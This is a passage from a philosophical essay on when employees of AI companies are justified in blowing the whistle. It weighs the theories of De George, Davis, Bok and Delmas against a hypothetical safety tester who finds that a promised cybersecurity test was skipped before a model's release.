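The theory fits how some AI insiders talk. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought that even safety work there would make him "complicit in the race". But resigning quietly would have ended his contribution, so the theory has trouble explaining why he should also warn the public. It also applies only to current insiders, which many people find counterintuitive because it excludes well-known whistleblowers such as Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. It would also exclude William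 Saunders, because he had left OpenAI before he testified to the Senate.

### Dissent, loyalty and accusation

The philosopher Sissela Bok focused more on what a whistleblower owes to everyone involved than on a single test. In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, Bok (1980) describes whistleblowers as sounding an alarm from within their own organisation about neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest. Such an alarm combines dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation, and each creates its own obligation. As a dissenter, the whistleblower should get her facts right. Because she is breaching loyalty to her colleagues, she should first look for a way to work with them to fix the problem. Because she is accusing people, she should be fair to them and examine her own motives.

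The last demand is hard for general warnings about AI to meet. Bok thought an alarm needed a present or imminent threat, because distant risks lack urgency and are hard to blame on particular people. A claim that the industry might kill everyone by 2030 has both problems. A tester's report that a manager cancelled a test before Friday's release has neither, but it could ruin the manager's career if it is wrong.

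### Delmas on unauthorised disclosure

Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, considers people who leak classified information in a democracy. She presumes that such leaks are wrong, because citizens have collectively decided who controls state secrets and a leaker overrides that decision. But she thinks a leak may be justified if it meets three conditions:

1. The government is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate.
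2. The leaker has tried lawful routes first, unless they would be useless.
3. The leaker takes serious precautions to limit the harm, such as editing the documents and choosing the recipients carefully.

The presumption against leaking is weaker for an AI developer's secrets because nobody elected its executives, although elected legislatures wrote the laws that protect those secrets. The first condition also suits AI well because it doesn't require the hidden policy to be illegal. If a company secretly planned to let its models build their successors without human supervision, an employee could argue that the public should debate the plan even before anyone has proved it dangerous.

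The public might reasonably want to debate almost anything about a frontier model, so an employee should at least check what the company has already said. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, but that these disclosures are often generic. Readers would not learn from a sentence about "AI risks" in an annual report that the company had skipped a cyberattack test.

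### Small chances of enormous harm

Suppose one engineer learns that her company's cars have a faulty part, and another learns that her company is about to release an untested AI model.

| | Faulty car part | Untested AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster if nobody speaks | 80% | 0.5% |
| Deaths if it happens | 25 | 100,000 |
| Expected deaths | 20 | 500 |

A test that requires the harm to be both serious and likely seems badly suited to AI. It would permit the first engineer to speak but not the second, even though the expected number of deaths from the model is 25 times higher.

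But replacing it with expected deaths would justify far too many alarms. If 200 employees each had an equally good reason to fear a different disaster with a 0.5% chance of happening, on average only one disaster would happen. If all 200 went to the newspapers, the public would hear 199 false alarms for every real one and might stop listening. A large enough harm would also justify whistleblowing even if it were extremely unlikely. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so anyone who couldn't rule out human extinction would have a better case than the car engineer.

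The best answer is to require strong evidence for the fact an employee discloses, and less for her forecast of what might follow. A fire inspector who finds a locked emergency exit doesn't have to show that a fire is likely. Likewise, the safety tester can document that nobody ran the test, even though she can't document an attack that hasn't happened. *A justification of whistleblowing* treats truthfulness and evidence as separate requirements, and she can meet both by attaching the log and admitting that she doesn't know how dangerous the model is. Requiring this evidence would stop most of the 200 alarms, because someone with only a general fear of AI has no log to attach.

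The standard should also depend on who receives the report. If a regulator's experts could check each of the 200 concerns privately for $50,000, checking them all would cost $10 million, a small price for finding one danger to 100,000 people. A weak suspicion can therefore justify a confidential report even when it would not justify a public one. Regulators largely lack the staff to check concerns about AI in the United States. This gives an employee a better case for going public, but it also means nobody can correct her first if she is wrong.

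### When internal routes are too slow or compromised

Read strictly, De George's third condition would require an employee to raise her concern internally, all the way up to the board, before going public, even if the company was releasing a dangerous model the next day. TU Delft's version is more sensible. It asks her to use as many internal procedures as is reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. EU law likewise lets workers go straight to the public when the danger is imminent.

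A short deadline is usually a reason to give the company less time to respond before reporting outside it, but seldom a reason to skip internal reporting. If the tester learns on Monday that the company will release the model on Friday, she can write to the board that morning and to the attorney general on Wednesday. The urgency depends partly on the kind of release. A company that runs the model on its own servers can still switch it off after release, but it can't take back published weights, so a warning about those is too late once they are out.

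She may also have reason to think the internal route is useless. Snowden did not go up the chain of command before he leaked, but Delmas points out that four NSA whistleblowers had already tried lawful routes. He could learn from their experience without trying those routes himself. One of the four, Thomas Drake, had complained to his superiors, two inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. He later gave unclassified documents to a newspaper, and the government charged him under the Espionage Act, then dropped those charges just before his trial.

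AI insiders can use the same reasoning, but they need to be careful with it. After OpenAI executives reportedly put speed ahead of two employees' warnings about monitoring, a colleague with the same worry would have good reason to doubt that those executives would act, but less reason to assume that the board would ignore her too.

If the manager who cancelled the test also receives the complaints, the tester has no duty to report to him, because doing so would mostly give him a chance to hide the evidence. She should still check with a trusted colleague that nobody ran the test, because the manager's conflict of interest doesn't make her any less likely to be mistaken.

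### Proof that could help an attacker

De George wants evidence that would convince an impartial observer, and for AI the most convincing evidence, such as working attack code that a model has written, can also be the most dangerous.

Delmas contrasts how Snowden and WikiLeaks handled dangerous documents. Snowden worked with journalists who edited his material before publication. WikiLeaks put 750,000 documents from Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst, online unedited. It arguably took too little care, although the release does not appear to have harmed military personnel.

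For the tester, editing could mean giving the full log only to the attorney general and publishing a version without the technical details. The published version may be enough to prove that the company broke its promise. Even the name of the missing test might show attackers which weakness nobody has looked for, so she could call it "a promised cybersecurity test" until the company has run it.

This duty limits what she publishes but does not require her to stay silent. If it did, a company could call every embarrassing fact hazardous to silence her. A company that objects to a particular detail should be able to explain to an independent expert how an attacker would use it.

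### What the job, the pay and the NDA change

An employee who signs an NDA makes a promise, and promises normally carry moral weight. Delmas argues that their weight depends partly on what was promised. In her example from the television series *The Sopranos*, a gangster would not be morally bound by a promise to hide his boss's murder of a colleague. An NDA is a much more respectable promise, and it does bind the employee to protect model weights and customers' data. But the NDA is a poor reason to hide a serious danger from the people at risk, who never agreed to the contract.

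The timing of the promise may also matter. If she signs an exit agreement after discovering the skipped test, she is taking money to hide a danger she already knows about. That makes breaking the agreement look worse, though signing it looks even worse. She could partly settle her debt to the company by returning the severance pay before she speaks.

Philosophers disagree about whether employees owe their company loyalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ronald Duska's argument that employment is an exchange of money for labour, which creates no such duty. Others think employees do owe loyalty, but that a serious enough harm can outweigh it. On either view, a large salary doesn't oblige an employee to stay silent about danger. It may strengthen a safety tester's obligation to speak up, because the company pays her to find dangers and the public relies on her work. Company rules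 that stop her from protecting people defeat the purpose of her job.

The harm an employee would suffer for speaking out is a better excuse for staying silent than a contract is. Few people think anyone has to make huge sacrifices for strangers, and Bouville argues that retaliation is so dreadful that morality must allow people not to blow the whistle. The excuse depends on what the employee would have left afterward, so it is much stronger for a data worker with no savings than for a researcher who is already rich from selling shares.

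But the excuse covers only actions that would actually harm the person who takes them. Someone who cannot risk a public accusation may still be able to send an anonymous tip to the attorney general. The excuse also does not cover lying. The tester may have a good excuse for not calling a reporter, but a much weaker one for signing a false statement that the test took place.

### The skipped test under both theories

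Suppose the tester has told her manager and the board, and neither has acted. She has the log, and her name is on a safety report that the company uses to reassure customers.

She has met the second and third of De George's conditions. The first is doubtful, because she believes the model could enable a severe attack but cannot say that it will. If a credible risk is enough to meet it, she is morally permitted to go public. She probably has no duty to do so, because the log proves only that the test is missing and she can't be sure that publicity would prevent an attack.

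Davis's test probably requires her to speak. If misleading customers about a severe danger is a serious wrong, her signature contributes to it for as long as she stays silent. The test doesn't depend on whether the company would respond.

Changing the facts shows how far the two theories can diverge. The table assumes that she has already tried the internal routes.

| Situation | De George | Davis |
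|---|---|---|
| Her name is on the misleading safety report | May speak if a credible risk is enough; probably no duty | Must speak |
| She works on another product and saw the log by chance | The same | No duty, because her work does not contribute |
| A late test finds the model safe, but the company lies about when it ran the test | No case for speaking, because no serious harm threatens | Must speak if the lie is a serious wrong and her work supports it |
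| The company kept every promise, but she has strong proof that the model will cause severe harm and that a warning would prevent it | Must speak | Must speak only if releasing the model is itself a serious wrong and her work contributes to it |

De George gives the better answer in the second and fourth cases, because the people in danger need the warning whether or not the employee helped cause the problem. Davis better explains why the tester can't leave her name on the report while she decides what else to do. If she withdraws her name, she may no longer be complicit, but customers will still be using a model that nobody has tested for cyberattacks.
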